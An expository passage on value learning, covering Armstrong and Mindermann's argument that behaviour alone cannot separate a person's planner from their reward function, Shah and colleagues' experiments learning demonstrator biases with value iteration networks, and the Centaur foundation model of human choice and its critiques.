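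Simplicity helps even less in telling a reward function from its negative. Engineers often write a problem as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, and neither form is clearly simpler. A machine that treated a cost function as a reward function would maximise what the person wants to minimise.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward function, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

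### Unlimited data

Christiano had described the same obstacle in 2015 with a thought experiment. In it, we have a computer with unlimited speed and memory and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every practical difficulty, but considers it wide open.

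Christiano doubts that it is any easier to describe how people depart from rationally pursuing their goals than to describe their behaviour completely. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises might well be reproductive success, which is not what we want to know.

The same problem limits the previous section's idea that many biases are good uses of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could in theory derive a planner by treating biases as the best policy for the environments in which people evolved. But this would assume that people's goals roughly match evolution's, which they don't.

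Looking inside the person's head might provide more information than their behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose hand only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

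If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from her opponent's manner, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But we would have to know that a particular variable represents her chance of winning, and variables in a brain aren't labelled. Watching her play hands in which she knows her opponent's cards would probably settle the question in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that drawing a conclusion from those hands already assumes a great deal about how people's actions relate to what they want.

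### What kind of assumption is enough

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them will be enough for an algorithm to learn the rest from data.

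*Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists several ways for an observer to learn the bias. The observer could limit the kinds of mistakes it considers or use evidence about how the brain plans. It could also assume that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do. The last assumption needs a rule for cases where the two conflict, such as when someone says they want to exercise but never goes to the gym.

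The modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out some of the worst explanations, such as that a commuter who always takes route A hates it. But it doesn't help us determine whether the commuter wants a short journey or likes route A, which is the most important question and the one the noise model already failed to settle.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

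Shah and colleagues tested how well an algorithm can learn a demonstrator's bias under a few weak assumptions. They assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which stops the algorithm from fitting a separate planner to each one. This still allows a planner that minimises reward, so they also assume either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward function in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

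Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns the probability of each action. These probabilities vary smoothly with the rewards and the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust either to match the demonstrator's behaviour. Adjusting the weights while holding the rewards fixed teaches the network how the demonstrator plans. To find the rewards that best explain what the demonstrator did, gradient descent adjusts the rewards and leaves the weights fixed.

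They use a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate repeatedly applying the Bellman equation. In each of ten rounds, one layer combines the values of neighbouring squares, and another takes the maximum over the possible actions. The network learns how moves affect the demonstrator's position, so it can represent someone who plans with the wrong probabilities.

When the rewards behind 7,000 policies are known, the algorithm trains the network on those policies. It then freezes the network and infers the rewards behind another 1,000.

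When no rewards are known, the algorithm first simulates 7,000 optimal policies and trains the network to copy them. It then uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator. Finally, it adjusts the network and the rewards together. Because the network starts close to optimal, it should learn a planner that makes some mistakes rather than one that pursues the opposite of what the demonstrator wants.

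The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the chance that a move would succeed, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a version that chose its moves by softmax, making 12 in all.

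For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, then used it to infer the biased demonstrator's rewards without adjusting it to that demonstrator. They gave each method's inferred rewards to a perfect planner and scored the method by the true reward the planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Rewards and penalties were roughly balanced, so a random guess would score about zero.

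| How the observer gets its planner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns it, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learns it, with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |

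The last row confirms Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. Without known rewards or a near-optimal starting point, the algorithm found planners and rewards that together explained the behaviour, but the rewards were useless.

With either assumption, learning the planner did better on average than assuming optimality or Boltzmann rationality. But the table shows that much of the gain came from working out whether the demonstrator was noisy. An observer who knew only this, and assumed Boltzmann rationality for noisy demonstrators and optimality for the others, would have averaged 86 per cent, the same as the algorithm that started from an optimal planner and 4 points below the one given some rewards.

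The two noisy hyperbolic discounters provide the clearest evidence that the network learned a bias. The algorithm given some of the rewards scored about 99 per cent on both, compared with 77 and 75 per cent under the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. Its whole advantage over the algorithm given no rewards came from these two demonstrators. On the other ten, both algorithms averaged about 88 per cent.

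In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he had expected known rewards to help much more, because they give the algorithm direct evidence about the biases. The paper suggests that the other algorithm did nearly as well because its starting assumption was true of most of the demonstrators.

Starting from an optimal planner is also an indirect way to build in the assumption that people are nearly optimal. Filan pointed out that the starting point's influence depends on how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is. Penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner would be easier to control, and Shah agreed that this was probably better.

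### The cost of an approximate planner

The neural network can only approximate good planning. Shah told Filan that its ten rounds were probably too few to represent optimal planning exactly. Shah once tried to work out by hand which weights would make the network optimal, and found that none would until he added another layer.

To measure how much the network's approximation reduced performance, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact near-optimal planner, which used the log-sum-exp equations from maximum causal entropy. For the optimal demonstrator, planning with the inferred rewards then achieved 98 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 87 per cent when they used the network that had learned from known rewards. This 11-point difference was larger than most of the gains from learning a bias.

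Even on demonstrators that didn't fit its assumptions, the exact planner beat the two approximate planners that had learned from the demonstrators' own behaviour. It scored between 96 and 99 per cent on the noise-free versions of the two hyperbolic discounters and the two demonstrators who misjudged their chances of moving successfully, while the learned planners scored between 82 and 92 per cent. On the short-sighted demonstrator, the exact planner scored 87.5 per cent, which was still better than either learned planner.

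The scoring partly explains this result. Shah told Filan that a high score depended mainly on identifying the most rewarding square in the grid. A demonstrator who takes a strange route to that square still reveals where it is, so a bias that changes only the route does little to lower the observer's score. This is consistent with the theorem that an algorithm can find the best policy if the person usually takes the best action. The test would be harder if biases more often led people to the wrong square.

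The exact planner scored 9 per cent on a demonstrator whose only fault was softmax noise and 48 per cent on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, which pulled its average over all 12 demonstrators down to 72 per cent. Shah and colleagues didn't test an exact planner with the right amount of noise. Shah told Filan that a researcher willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would get better results without the neural network.

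The paper concludes that, for now, observers need a compromise between a fully flexible planner and one based on known human biases. Simulations by Chan and colleagues support this, since in many cases knowing only the general type of bias was much better than assuming noise.

### Good predictions and worthless rewards

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same. For the optimal demonstrator, the network with no starting point predicted the most actions, 72 per cent, but its inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the maximum. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent of actions, but its inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum.

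The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because several actions are often equally good and a method can pick a different one from the demonstrator. Still, an observer who chose the method that predicted best would have picked the one with worthless rewards, even when testing it on grids it had never seen. Changing the walls tests whether the planner and the reward function work together, but not whether the reward function is useful with a different planner.

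### From simulated demonstrators to people

The experiment gave the algorithms far more information than they could get from a real person. They trained on thousands of complete policies, each giving the demonstrator's action in every square of a grid. The demonstrator also had the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

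The network could represent only some false beliefs. Moves worked the same way in every grid, so the network could learn that a demonstrator always misjudged the chance of slipping. It could not represent someone who misread one map but not another, as the commuter did with the bridge.

Learning from known rewards also requires tasks in which researchers know what people want. Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, and Ghosal and colleagues used coloured tiles, but both had to assign the goals. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. If two tickets give twice the chance of winning the same prize, they should be worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas someone may value $200 at less than twice as much as $100. But this works only if people treat probabilities accurately. Under prospect theory, doubling a small chance of winning less than doubles the weight people give it, so the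 method assumes people don't have one of the biases a researcher might want to learn.

By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sympathetic to Boltzmann rationality. He thought a planner mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected that using the Boltzmann model would lead a machine to mistake systematic errors for preferences. He also expected a helpful machine to learn much more from asking questions, reading, and checking its plans with people than from watching what they do.

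### Large models of human choice

Researchers now have much more data on how people choose than Shah and colleagues did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They built a model called Centaur by writing out each experiment as text and training a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices.

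Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than the psychologists' specialised models in all but one experiment. It gave people's actual choices an average probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models (both geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods). It also predicted choices better when an experiment had a new cover story or a third option, and it improved on the original Llama model in logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data.

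Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on predicting choices, simulating participants, and matching brain activity, but not on inferring what people wanted. Later work, such as *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), has continued in the same direction. No published study appears to use Centaur or a similar model to infer rewards.

In principle, Centaur could serve as a planner. Many of the experiments state how many points each choice earns, so a researcher could describe a situation with different possible payoffs, use Centaur to estimate how likely the observed choices are under each, and apply Bayes' theorem. This would resemble Shah and colleagues' method of learning from known rewards, with thousands of real people in place of simulated ones. But people in an experiment may care about things besides points, such as finishing quickly or relieving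 boredom, and the mistakes they make with points in a laboratory may differ from those they make with a thesis or a gym membership.

A planner has to respond to a change in the reward as a person would, which Centaur doesn't always do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well when it is given their earlier ones, but often behaves differently from people when it has to produce a whole series of choices by itself. In one task, the better option changed without warning, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. Its accurate predictions may depend partly on being given the person's recent choices, which reveal their habits without requiring the model to compute what a person with a given reward function would do.

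Binz and colleagues also report more encouraging simulations of a task designed to separate people who plan ahead from those who repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduced the mixture of both found among people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions what this proves, since Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating where a first choice will lead. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A similar model could learn to predict people whose memories became clearer with time, which no serious theory of memory allows.

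Accurate predictions don't separate wants from mistakes, but they might still help researchers write better explicit planners. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a candidate rule in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule didn't. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A weighted average of the two rules, counting positive ratings and following the more reliable expert, predicted choices about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to write down.

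An observer could use the improved rule as part of a planner, but would still have to decide whether giving extra weight to the reliable expert is a mistake. Some extra weight makes sense if that expert really is more reliable, but too much would be a bias. The right amount depends on how accurate the experts are and on what the person wants from the product, which people's choices alone don't reveal.
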